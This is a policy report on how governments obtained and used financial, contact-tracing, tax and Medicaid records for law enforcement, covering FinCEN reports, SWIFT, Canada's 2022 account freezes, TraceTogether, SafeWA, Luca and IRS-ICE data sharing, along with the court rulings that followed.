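Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2025. About 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database of these reports directly.

Institutions filed roughly 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal during those years. The figure for suspicious activity reports is unknown because agencies largely do not record how they use them (GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022)).

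FinCEN's oversight is also weaker than it appears from the portal figures. In 2023, nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data into their own systems and combine it with other files. FinCEN requires these agencies to log their searches but does not track what they do with the copies. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies with this access made 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches. The German deportation office in Amsterdam also worked from its own copy of the Dutch register, but for a very different purpose.

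Law enforcement agencies consider the reports valuable. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched them in 94 per cent of their cases in 2025. That year the FBI arrested 5,957 people it could tie to at least one report. The reports also help fraud victims. In 2025 FinCEN used its contacts abroad to help freeze $182 million in stolen money, of which $95.5 million went back to victims.

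These figures do not show how many cases would have failed without the reports. In 2025, 88.6 per cent of new IRS criminal cases had a main suspect who appeared in a filing, but only 11.7 per cent of cases began with a filing. Someone under investigation for financial crime is likely to have moved a lot of cash, and so to have a report on file whether or not it helps the case. In most cases the reports probably added detail to an investigation that had started elsewhere.

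Investigators also use some fields much more than others. An estimated 94 per cent of agencies used account numbers at least occasionally. About 60 per cent rarely or never used the customer's gender, a field FinCEN had added to the form at law enforcement's request. Banks still fill it in on 77 per cent of cash reports.

### The Treasury and SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. These messages typically name the payer and the recipient and give their account numbers, though SWIFT itself holds no customer accounts. In 2001 it kept copies of its messages at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so the copy of a payment message between two European banks that was held in Virginia was subject to American law.

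Soon after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began sending SWIFT administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. SWIFT could not easily pick out individual payments, so it handed over large batches of messages. Treasury analysts stored them in a separate database and could search it only for people suspected of links to terrorism. SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them.

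The programme remained secret until The New York Times revealed it in June 2006. Officials credited it with helping to capture Hambali, a leader of the group behind the 2002 Bali bombing. In September 2006 the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection rules by supplying so much data for so long without adequate safeguards.

SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from 2010 it kept messages between European banks out of the United States. Moving the data gave European institutions a power that their privacy laws had not given them, because the Treasury now needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. It accepted a second version in July, which added several limits:

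- The Treasury must justify each request, and Europol, the EU's police agency, checks it before SWIFT sends anything.
- Analysts may search the data only in terrorism cases.
- The Treasury must delete messages it has not extracted after five years.
- An EU appointee monitors the searches in Washington.

Europol's check was weak at first. In 2011 its supervisory body found that the American requests were too general for Europol to judge whether they met the conditions. The agreement also did not address access by other means. In 2013 documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency had separately targeted SWIFT's network. The European Parliament called for the EU to suspend the agreement, but the European Commission kept it.

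There is no public evidence that the Treasury used the SWIFT data against ordinary tax evaders or drug dealers. The agreement defines terrorism by what people do and why, so an American decision to call a cartel terrorist does not automatically bring drug cases under the agreement. The programme was a large, secret change in how the messages were used, but its limit to terrorism appears to have held. Outside monitors oversaw that limit, while searches of FinCEN's downloaded data have no such oversight.

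### Canada's account freezes

In late January 2022, truckers and other opponents of COVID-19 restrictions blocked streets around Canada's parliament in Ottawa, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act of 1988 for the first time. An economic order took effect the next day and lasted until 23 February.

The order covered banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022), it made them do three things:

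- check continually whether they held property of anyone involved, directly or indirectly, in a prohibited protest
- stop serving that person
- report the property to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police, or to the intelligence service

The order required banks to freeze accounts. They needed no court order, and customers could not sue them for complying in good faith. Banks could already freeze accounts when they suspected crime, but they normally had some discretion.

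The RCMP sent financial institutions information about 57 people and companies, and the institutions checked the names against their customer records. The information included people's sex and height, previous dealings with the police, and whether they had been suspects or witnesses in other cases. Banks also used their own monitoring software to look for accounts connected with the protests. Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, testified that most account freezes resulted from RCMP information (Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022)).

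Official totals of frozen accounts and products vary because agencies counted at different times and in different ways. Public Safety Canada's briefing *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) gives 246 frozen financial products as of 23 February. The RCMP later counted at least 257 accounts. Jacques put the number at about 280 products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about 8 million Canadian dollars. One payment company's account held 3.8 million of that. The six largest banks, with more than 60 million customers between them, froze 180 accounts.

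Few people lost access to their money, and institutions had unfrozen all the accounts by 24 February. The freezes also affected people who had not protested, because banks could freeze accounts that protesters shared with others. At the later public inquiry, witnesses described joint account holders who had struggled to pay for prescriptions. Banks had no duty to notify customers, and told some only after freezing their accounts. The investment firm Wealthsimple believed it had to freeze retirement savings too, although it thought customers were unlikely to use them to fund a protest.

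Many Canadians feared that small donors would lose their accounts. Jacques's department told the finance committee that this could happen to someone who had given $20, though it was very unlikely. The RCMP said it gave banks no information on donors, and the banks' association denied that its members had used leaked donor lists.

The police used the freezes mainly to pressure protesters. According to the RCMP's *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022), the aim was to "strongly encourage individuals to leave the illegal protests". Canada's anti-money-laundering agency, FINTRAC, played little part. It has no power to freeze accounts, and Barry MacKillop, its deputy director for intelligence, testified that he had seen no money laundering as such.

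The identity records made the freezes easier, but it is hard to say by how much. Banks know their customers' names even without a law requiring it. Verified details help them tell apart two people with the same name, and neither the banks' association nor the finance department knew of any mistaken freeze. Cryptocurrency offers a partial comparison. The exchange Newton Crypto could block payments from its platform to addresses on an RCMP list, but it could not freeze bitcoin in wallets that people controlled themselves. No company held that bitcoin, so the police had nobody to send an order to.

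### The rulings on the freezes

The public inquiry that the Emergencies Act requires reported in February 2023. Its head, Paul Rouleau, found that the government had met the high threshold for using the act. But he concluded that the financial measures had affected people they should not have, because the government had meant to target only leaders and major supporters (The Canadian Press' *Inquiry into Emergencies Act rules measures applied under law were mostly justified* (2023)). He also thought the measures should have included humanitarian exceptions.

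In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled that no national emergency had justified using the Emergencies Act. He held that freezing accounts was a seizure and giving the RCMP bank information was a search, and that both were unreasonable because no objective standard governed them (JURIST, *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act*, 2024).

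On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the ruling. Its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), calls the way the government carried out the order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". The court objected that banks had to disclose property without a warrant or set procedure whenever they had "reason to believe" it belonged to a protester. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026), the court found that the banks had been "effectively deputized" as RCMP agents.

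Under *Miller*, an American court might well have decided that handing over the records was not a search. But even the Canadian rulings came too late to help the account holders, who had regained access to their money almost two years before the first one.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government has asked the Court to decide, among other questions, whether the freezes unjustifiably limited constitutional rights (Attorney General of Canada 2026, *Memorandum of Argument*). If the government wins, a future cabinet could more easily give banks similar orders.

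### Customers refused service

Identity and reporting rules can also harm customers who are never investigated. Banks sometimes refuse or drop whole types of customer because serving them seems likely to cause trouble with regulators, a practice known as de-risking. Money transfer firms, foreign banks and charities that work in conflict zones have often complained of it.

In 2018 GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that about 80 per cent had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may well have been launderers, but the survey could not show how many. A 2023 Treasury review concluded that profit was the main factor in de-risking, but compliance costs affect profit. At 11 banks that GAO studied, identity checks made up 29 per cent of compliance costs and reporting another 28 per cent. For a small customer, the checks may cost more than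 the account earns.

Many American states allow cannabis sales that federal law has long prohibited, so since 2014 FinCEN has expected banks to file a suspicious activity report on every cannabis business they serve. About 13 per cent of these reports record that the bank ended the relationship, and roughly 80 per cent flag nothing suspicious beyond the cannabis itself (The Marijuana Herald, *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules*, 2025). The share of customers who lost an account may be higher than 13 per cent, because banks file repeated reports on each business they keep. The figures also leave out businesses that banks rejected at the start.

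Penalties encourage banks to be cautious. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in the 2025 fiscal year, almost all of it on TD Bank for failing to monitor and report suspicious payments. A bank that drops an honest baker loses only one customer. She may never learn why it happened, because the bank cannot tell her whether it reported her.

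## Contact-tracing records in Singapore, Germany and Australia

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments asked people to record whom they met or where they went. They promised that only contact tracers would use the information, whereas banks collect customer records partly for investigators to use. Police in Singapore, Western Australia and the German city of Mainz obtained some of the contact-tracing data anyway. Two other systems kept their data out of police investigations, one because of a strict law and the other because it held no names.

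### How TraceTogether worked

Singapore launched the TraceTogether phone app in March 2020 and later handed out small tokens that people could carry instead. Suppose Mei and Ravi eat at neighbouring tables in a food court. Their devices detect each other by Bluetooth and swap codes that stand in for their owners. Mei's device stores Ravi's code in encrypted form and deletes it after 25 days. If Mei tests positive, the health ministry sends her a PIN, which she enters to upload her log to a government server. Officials then match Ravi's code to his name and phone number and call him.

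An infographic from Smart Nation, the government's digital programme, shows that the logs stayed on people's devices until they uploaded them, while the government server held everyone's contact details and identity numbers. When someone left the scheme, officials deleted those details. After that, nobody could decrypt the person's codes on other people's devices, according to Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*. Identifying people from the encounters stored on millions of devices therefore depended on the central record.

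TraceTogether did not record where people met. A separate check-in system, SafeEntry, recorded which premises people visited and when, and stored these records on a government server.

### A promise that was already wrong

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. But Siew (2021) points out in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* that the police had already asked for some of the data in May, while investigating a murder.

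The police had this power under section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which is far older than the app. It lets an officer who considers data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation order anyone with access to it to hand over a copy (quoted in Asia Law Network, 2021). Nobody had to approve a new use, and the public had no way of knowing about one.

Balakrishnan later gave Parliament a timeline, which the Singapore news site Mothership (2021) reported. He said he had not read section 20, and that police use of the data had not occurred to him or his engineers. In late October 2020 a member of the public asked him whether he was certain the police would not use the data in murder cases. His staff checked, and told him that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. After "sleepless nights", he discussed with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. In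 early December an MP, Christopher de Souza, filed a parliamentary question on the subject.

The public found out that Singapore's police could obtain TraceTogether data when Desmond Tan, a home affairs minister, answered a parliamentary question on 4 January 2021. He confirmed that the police could obtain any data for criminal investigations, including data from the contact-tracing app (Tan 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The same day, the government removed the clause in the app's privacy statement that limited the data to contact tracing and added one about police powers, according to BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder*.

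Balakrishnan had therefore known for about two months that his promise was wrong. During that time the app passed the government's target of 70 per cent of the population, and some new users probably relied on his promise.

In a speech the next day, Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of the CPC", the Criminal Procedure Code (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). He argued that the police could also demand phone and banking records, and that they could get TraceTogether logs only by making someone involved in an investigation produce a phone or token. K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, asked how a murder victim's family would react if the police ignored such evidence (South China Morning Post, *Coronavirus*).

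### The February 2021 law

The government then rushed a bill through Parliament, which passed it on 2 February. Public agencies could now use identifiable contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, or for investigating and prosecuting seven categories of serious offence. Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists them:

- crimes involving firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons
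- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault

These limits overrode any other law, so the police could no longer use section 20 to bypass them. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. The law also required the government to delete the data once the pandemic no longer justified collecting it.

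The law narrowed what the police could do, but it also made permanent an exception that the original promise had ruled out. MPs disagreed about which of these mattered more. The opposition Workers' Party voted for the bill because it restricted the police, although it would have preferred no police use at all. The smaller Progress Singapore Party voted against it, and its MP Leong Mun Wai urged the government to "keep to its original promise" (Fan (2021), in *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*). Before Parliament had passed the list, an MP from the governing party asked whether it could also cover offences against young children.

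Oversight stayed inside the government. One MP suggested an independent channel for complaints, but Balakrishnan replied that an official under the Government Data Office would investigate them.

### Judging the harm in Singapore

According to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022), the May 2020 request was the only one the police ever made. They reportedly obtained nothing useful from it, and there is no sign that the data led them to a wrong suspect or exposed anyone's private life. The direct harm and the benefit were therefore both close to nil, although Balakrishnan had defended police access with the example of a kidnapped child whose parents find the child's token and beg the police to unlock it.

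The main possible harm was to contact tracing, which works only if people carry their devices. Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher, said that citizens felt they had been "baited and switched" (RSIS's *Coronavirus* (2021)). There was little sign of this in the enrolment figures. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. By the end of April 2021, 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to leave.

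These figures are weak evidence that trust survived, because people who distrusted the app did not need to deregister. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, described users who switched it on to check in somewhere and switched it off once inside. They still counted as participants, though their phones recorded no contacts while it was off. The government was also planning to make TraceTogether the only way to check in at many venues, which gave people a practical reason to stay enrolled.

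### Western Australia's check-in records

Police in Western Australia made more use of contact-tracing data. The state launched a check-in app called SafeWA on 25 November 2020. People scanned a code at the door of a café or stadium, and the app sent their name, phone number, location and time of arrival to a central database. The government promised to use the records only for contact tracing and to keep them for 28 days. From 5 December, people had to provide these details, through the app or otherwise, to enter certain venues. Those who didn't comply faced up to a year in prison or a 50,000-dollar fine.

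A week later a gunman killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at a Perth speedway. On 14 December police obtained an order for the speedway's check-ins under a law on business records. The state's lawyers advised that a health department's contact-tracing file counted as a business record, though Morris and Bunn (2023), in *When Trust Fails Purpose*, doubt that it does. Refusing such an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the department handed over 1,639 check-ins on 23 December.

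By late May 2021 the police had applied for SafeWA data seven times and received it three times, obtaining records on more than 2,400 people. Within six months, the requests had widened from a gangland murder to a stabbing, a possible breach of quarantine and an assault that left someone with a cut lip. Police also used the state's travel-pass records, which they managed themselves, in more than a dozen investigations, including some into drugs and the breach of a restraining order.

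The check-in data may not have helped solve the murder. Associated Press' *Police in Australia co-opted COVID-19 apps to fight crime* reports that the gunman crawled in through a hole in the fence, so he presumably never checked in. Ordinary phone data and security cameras placed him at the scene. A gunsmith had also logged a replacement barrel for his rifle in a firearms database built for policing, which led detectives to the old barrel and a ballistic match.

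The head of the health department warned the police commissioner in March 2021 that police access to check-in app data could damage public confidence. The premier, Mark McGowan, also tried to negotiate, but the police refused to stop. McGowan told parliament the commissioner had advised that officers could lawfully access any information unless a law expressly prevented it (iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*). The commissioner had also signed the emergency directions that made checking in compulsory.

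The state's auditor general learned of the police access during a routine audit in March 2021, but the public did not hear of it until June. The government introduced a ban on 15 June, and parliament passed it two days later. The ban allowed the state to use check-in data only for contact tracing and closely related purposes, not for general criminal investigations. It covered all data collected since check-ins became compulsory and blocked police requests that the health department had not yet answered. Morris and Bunn conclude from how quickly the ban passed that the government could have provided the same protection at the start.

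### The law that covered COVIDSafe

Australia's federal government had done this a year earlier. Its app, COVIDSafe, recorded Bluetooth encounters much as TraceTogether did. Before launching it in April 2020, the health minister issued an order that limited the data to contact tracing and a few supporting uses and made any other use a crime. The order overrode any inconsistent Australian law, as did the act that Parliament passed to replace it in May 2020. The police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the COVIDSafe rules.

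The override clause was the crucial difference from Singapore's early promise and SafeWA's. Those promises stated the governments' intentions but left general police powers in force. The federal government had checked for such powers and overridden them before collecting any data.

An inspector-general reviewed whether Australia's intelligence agencies complied with the law on COVIDSafe data. The agencies had collected some of the data incidentally, which the law allowed. iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months* says this could happen when agencies execute warrants. For example, an agency that lawfully copies a suspect's phone may also copy the app's log. A later report to the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted or used the data.

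### Luca and the Mainz investigation

From November 2020, Germany also had a strict rule that contact details collected under its infection protection law could be used only for contact tracing. Many restaurants used a private app called Luca, on which guests scanned a code when they arrived and logged out when they left. Both the venue and the local health office had to consent before anyone could read a guest's details (DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022)). Luca's operator, culture4life, said it often received police requests and routinely refused them.

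In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Investigators looking for witnesses went to the health office, which obtained the details of 21 guests through a Covid contact-tracing app whose encryption required two parties to cooperate. The office passed the details to the police, who contacted and questioned the guests. The health office had reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant at the police's request, according to Murphy (2022), in *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*.

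When the press reported the case in January 2022, the authorities involved admitted acting unlawfully. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, opened proceedings. He was alarmed that prosecutors and health officials had either not known the law or ignored it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022).

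Two months later, the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, reviewed the file and concluded that the access had been lawful after all. The state justice minister, Herbert Mertin, reported this to a parliamentary committee but offered to explain the reasoning only in a closed session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022)).

The same office explained its view more openly in four other cases, all involving paper forms that guests filled in at venues without an app. In three of them, two attempted killings and a suspected gang theft, it decided that the seriousness of the crime outweighed the guests' privacy. In the fourth, police had used a man's own form to identify him after he made sexual insults to a waitress. Prosecutors dropped that case because they considered his details unusable.

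Prosecutors had thus read a seemingly absolute rule as allowing exceptions for serious crime, a result close to what Singapore's Parliament had written into law. Kugelmann found the text unambiguous. Mertin thought that courts should decide such questions case by case, and that the federal parliament could amend the law if it wanted a different result.

### Keeping encounters on the phone

Germany's official app, the Corona-Warn-App, used a system that Apple and Google had built into their phone software. If Mei and Ravi had lived in Berlin, it would have worked like this:

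1. Their phones broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes, and each phone stored the codes it received.
2. When Mei tested positive, she could choose to upload the keys from which her phone had generated its codes. She did not give her name.
3. Ravi's phone downloaded the keys of everyone who had reported an infection and compared them with its own log.
4. It found a match and warned him. No official learned that the two had met.

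The health authority had no list linking the codes to names, so police could not have identified the restaurant's guests by asking it. The system also did not track locations (9to5Mac, 2022). An officer who seized Ravi's phone would have found a list of random codes. Even a match with an uploaded key would have shown only that he had been near some infected person.

This protection also prevented officials from calling Ravi, checking that he was isolating or seeing how an outbreak was spreading. They had to rely on him to act on the warning. Singapore's government credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half.

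Vanessa Teague, a privacy researcher at the Australian National University, told the Associated Press that New Zealand and the United Kingdom had check-in systems that did not collect people's whereabouts in central databases.

### Whether law or storage decided the outcome

| System | Where the records were | Rule on police use | Known use in criminal investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Encounters on devices, names with the government | General police powers until February 2021, then serious offences only | One request |
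| SafeWA | Central database | General police powers until June 2021, then a ban | Seven applications, three granted |
| COVIDSafe | Encounters on phones, names with the government | Ban from the start, overriding other laws | None |
| Luca | Encrypted, readable with the consent of venue and health office | Ban, which prosecutors later read as allowing exceptions | One case, 21 people |
| Corona-Warn-App | Random codes on phones, no names | Little to apply it to | None |

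In Australia, SafeWA stored its data in the same way before and after June 2021, and only the legal ban on police access put the data out of their reach. TraceTogether and COVIDSafe stored data in similar ways under different laws, and police used only TraceTogether data, although a difference of one request could easily be chance.

Luca and the Corona-Warn-App both operated in Germany under the same restrictive attitude to health data, but investigators got names only from Luca, because only Luca stored them. Splitting the data between several holders protected it less than it seemed to. In both Singapore and Mainz, a government health body could turn the records into names, so the police needed only that body's cooperation, plus a device in Singapore or a venue's consent in Mainz.

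The German ban failed because officials did not follow it, and their superiors later interpreted it as not binding those officials. TraceTogether stored data on users' devices, but this safeguard failed because the police could order people to hand the devices over. A system that recorded no names would have prevented both failures, but it is an option only where the operator does not need to know who the users are.

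### What became of the data

Western Australia's check-ins were due for deletion after 28 days, with some exceptions. According to its November 2022 terms of use (luca 2022), Luca's operator had by then switched off contact tracing and deleted the related data. The state that includes Mainz had already cancelled its contract. Bavaria had also dropped Luca for the Corona-Warn-App within weeks of the Mainz reports (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung*, 2022). Its ministers attributed the decision mainly to the arrival of the Omicron variant.

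Deleting a central database does not remove copies made elsewhere. When the OAIC audited Australian health authorities, one risk it identified was that three had copied COVIDSafe data into their own paper or electronic records.

Singapore's health ministry stopped all uploads of Bluetooth logs on 26 April 2022 (Ministry of Health, *TraceTogether Data*, 2023). By February 2023 it had deleted the identifiable contact-tracing data, but the government kept users' registration details in case a dangerous new variant appeared. The government deleted those too by 1 February 2024 and dismantled the system (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

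The one exception is the data from the May 2020 murder, which the police will keep indefinitely. In February 2021 Balakrishnan had told Parliament that the government would delete data used in investigations once the court proceedings were over. The ministry says the police are keeping the murder data because someone could challenge the conviction or sentence many years later, and the police might then have to disclose it.

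## Tax and health records used for immigration enforcement in the United States

In 2025, American immigration officials obtained tax and health records after the administration reinterpreted existing statutes. Singapore's police had similarly relied on a power older than the contact-tracing app to obtain its data. For census answers in 1942, by contrast, Congress had changed the law. The administration mainly wanted current home addresses from both the tax and health records.

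### Why undocumented workers file tax returns

People who work in the United States without legal status still owe tax on their earnings. Those who cannot get a Social Security number can apply to the IRS for an individual taxpayer identification number, or ITIN. About 3.8 million returns for 2022 included at least one ITIN, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The filers reported about $14.4 billion in income tax and $6.5 billion in Social Security and Medicare taxes.

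Filing also benefits the workers, because many can claim refunds and a record of paying tax helps with many green card applications as evidence of "good moral character" and of having lived in the country. The IRS encouraged them to file, and told The Washington Post in 2017 that the law did not authorise it to share their data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. A return includes a home address, which the IRS needs to send letters and refund cheques.

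### What section 6103 protects

Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential, along with nearly everything else the IRS knows about a taxpayer, unless a statute expressly allows disclosure. It has several exceptions for crimes unrelated to tax, which Congressional Research Service's *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2025) sets out:

- Investigators need a court order for information that came from the taxpayer, such as the income on a return.
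- They also need a court order to get such information in order to find a fugitive.
- They need only a written request for information from other sources, such as a bank's report of interest paid.

The administration relied on the last exception, paragraph (i)(2). Disclosing information that comes from the taxpayer generally requires a court order. Under that paragraph, however, "a taxpayer's identity" does not count as such information, and the code defines identity to include the mailing address, even though the address on a return comes from the taxpayer.

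The paragraph also requires the request to give the taxpayer's name and address, the criminal statute involved and the reason the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case. Being in the country without permission is usually a civil matter, so the exception does not cover ordinary deportations.

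### The agreement of April 2025

The IRS and ICE signed a memorandum of understanding on 7 April 2025, under which ICE would send the IRS the names and addresses of people under criminal investigation, chiefly for failing to leave after a final removal order. The IRS would check that each request was complete and reply with the last address it had for that person.

At the time, the IRS's manual stated that requests for an address alone "do not comply" with paragraph (i)(2), as Parker Tax Publishing notes. Acting commissioner Melanie Krause announced her resignation the same week, after two months in the post (FOX6's *ICE, IRS agreement*). Several other IRS leaders left after the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Improperly Shares Immigrants' Data with ICE* (2026).

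ICE wanted the addresses because its own can be out of date. Suppose an immigration judge ordered a roofer named Luis to leave the country in 2015, and he has moved three times since. ICE's file has his name, perhaps a tax number, and his 2015 address. Every spring Luis files a tax return from his current home because he is due a refund. ICE has little use for his income, but its officers could use the address on the return to find him.

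### What the IRS handed over

ICE sought data on as many as 7 million taxpayers, according to Brookings. In the summer of 2025 it sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people. The IRS matched fewer than 4 per cent of them and supplied 47,289 addresses.

The IRS matched 42,695 of these people by name and tax number, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). It checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postal code, and did not compare the address with its own records. Some entries read "Unknown Address" or had no street. In February 2026 an IRS official, Dottie Romo, admitted in a sworn declaration that the IRS had answered some incomplete requests. She estimated that these made up less than 5 per cent of the total, or fewer than about 2,400 people.

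Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing one of the lawsuits, concluded that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times (CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS 'Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times'*). Her figure includes every address the IRS released without the check the law requires, while Romo's includes only the cases where a check would have found a problem.

The address rule is meant to let agencies ask only about people they have already specifically identified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. Without the rule, ICE could search IRS records like a directory, using a list of names and numbers. The government told the court that a single ICE employee had received all the addresses.

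ICE has stated that it did not use the addresses to deport anyone.

### The arguments over the tax data

The government relied on the wording of paragraph (i)(2), which requires the Treasury to answer a proper request and expressly exempts a taxpayer's identity, including the address, from the stricter rules. The paragraph does not require an agency to ask for other information as well. The government also argued that the identity clause would have no effect if agencies could not obtain addresses this way. On its reading, ICE had to supply only the last address in its own files, in good faith, and the IRS did not have to check whether that address was current.

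Four organisations that serve immigrants argued that Congress never meant the paragraph for finding people:

- The tax code requires a court order to locate a fugitive. If an agency could get the address by letter, nobody would need the order.
- Throughout section 6103, Congress gave more protection to what taxpayers supply themselves. Even in terrorism cases, investigators without a court order can get a taxpayer's identity only alongside other information.
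- Congress added the identity clause later to solve a paperwork problem. An agency that was entitled to a bank's report needed to know whose report it was.
- The IRS had previously read the paragraph as they did, and had not properly explained why it changed its mind.

They also argued that the law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's current address. On that reading, ICE could not use paragraph (i)(2) to find people, because it would already need to have their addresses. Another group of challengers, including labour unions, argued that ICE's requests were really for civil immigration enforcement rather than criminal investigations (Thomson Reuters).

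### Three lawsuits

| Case | What it challenged | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent | The text of the agreement | Judge refused to block it in May 2025; appeals court agreed in February 2026 |
| Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS | How the IRS carried it out | Judge barred the IRS from sharing outside the strict terms of the law in November 2025; appeals court agreed in September 2026 |
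| Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent | The agencies' sharing and use of the data | Judge barred ICE from using the addresses in February 2026; appeals court heard the case in October |

The D.C. Circuit decided the appeals in the first two cases, and its rulings are compatible. In the first, the judges found the text of paragraph (i)(2) "crystal clear" and accepted the government's reading. They stressed that the paragraph sets strict conditions, and they did not rule on how the IRS had applied it.

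In the second, they found that the IRS had probably broken two of those conditions. Its procedure did not require ICE to supply an address and did not restrict the data to officials working on the case. The government had argued that an officer could be "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation that begins with a broad look at an agency's data. Kollar-Kotelly had rejected this because the phrase excludes someone who merely passes the information on.

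The taxpayers therefore won on two administrative details. ICE could in principle fix both by sending smaller requests that come from named investigators and include each taxpayer's full address, and the February ruling suggests that the D.C. Circuit would allow it.

The Massachusetts case may test the wider question. According to Shaw, the government argued in an August 2026 brief that the law authorised the disclosures and that the community groups had no standing to sue. At the hearing on 7 October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's private returns (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

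Congress could settle the question by amending the paragraph. In March 2026 a House member introduced a resolution to demand records of the arrangement, and the IRS's chief executive mostly declined to answer questions about it at a hearing.

### Medicaid enrolment data

The federal government and the states jointly run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Most undocumented immigrants cannot get full federal coverage, but Medicaid can pay for their emergency care, and some states use their own money to cover more of them. States send enrolment records to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which uses them to run the programme.

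ICE had a policy, dating from at least 2013, of not using these records for immigration enforcement. The government publicised the policy to patients and, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, explicitly told people enrolling about it.

In June 2025 the Medicaid agency began sending patient data to homeland security officials without announcing it. Twenty states led by California sued on 1 July, and two more joined later. An agreement of 9 July gave ICE direct access to databases holding more than 78 million people's records (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*). Judge Vince Chhabria found that ICE mainly wanted the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully, yet it appeared to have access to all the data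 on every patient.

### The rulings on Medicaid

On 12 August 2025 Judge Chhabria blocked the use of the states' data, but he did not find the sharing unlawful in itself. He ruled in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the agencies had probably acted arbitrarily. In what he called a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal", they had dropped a policy that patients relied on without weighing the harm to Medicaid or considering whether addresses alone would be enough. The agencies could try again after a proper decision process, which they reported completing in November.

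The government now argued that one immigration statute entitles the Department of Homeland Security to any information in federal records on the "identity and location of aliens", and that another gives it access to relevant information held by other agencies. It added that foreigners must generally give the department their address anyway. ICE therefore considered that the reliance of people in the country unlawfully on the old policy deserved "little to no weight".

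The states replied that a right to request data does not authorize the health department to share it. They cited four sets of privacy rules, including the Privacy Act and the health-privacy law HIPAA. They also argued that the agencies should have consulted the public first, and that the change imposed a new condition on Medicaid funding after the states had accepted the money.

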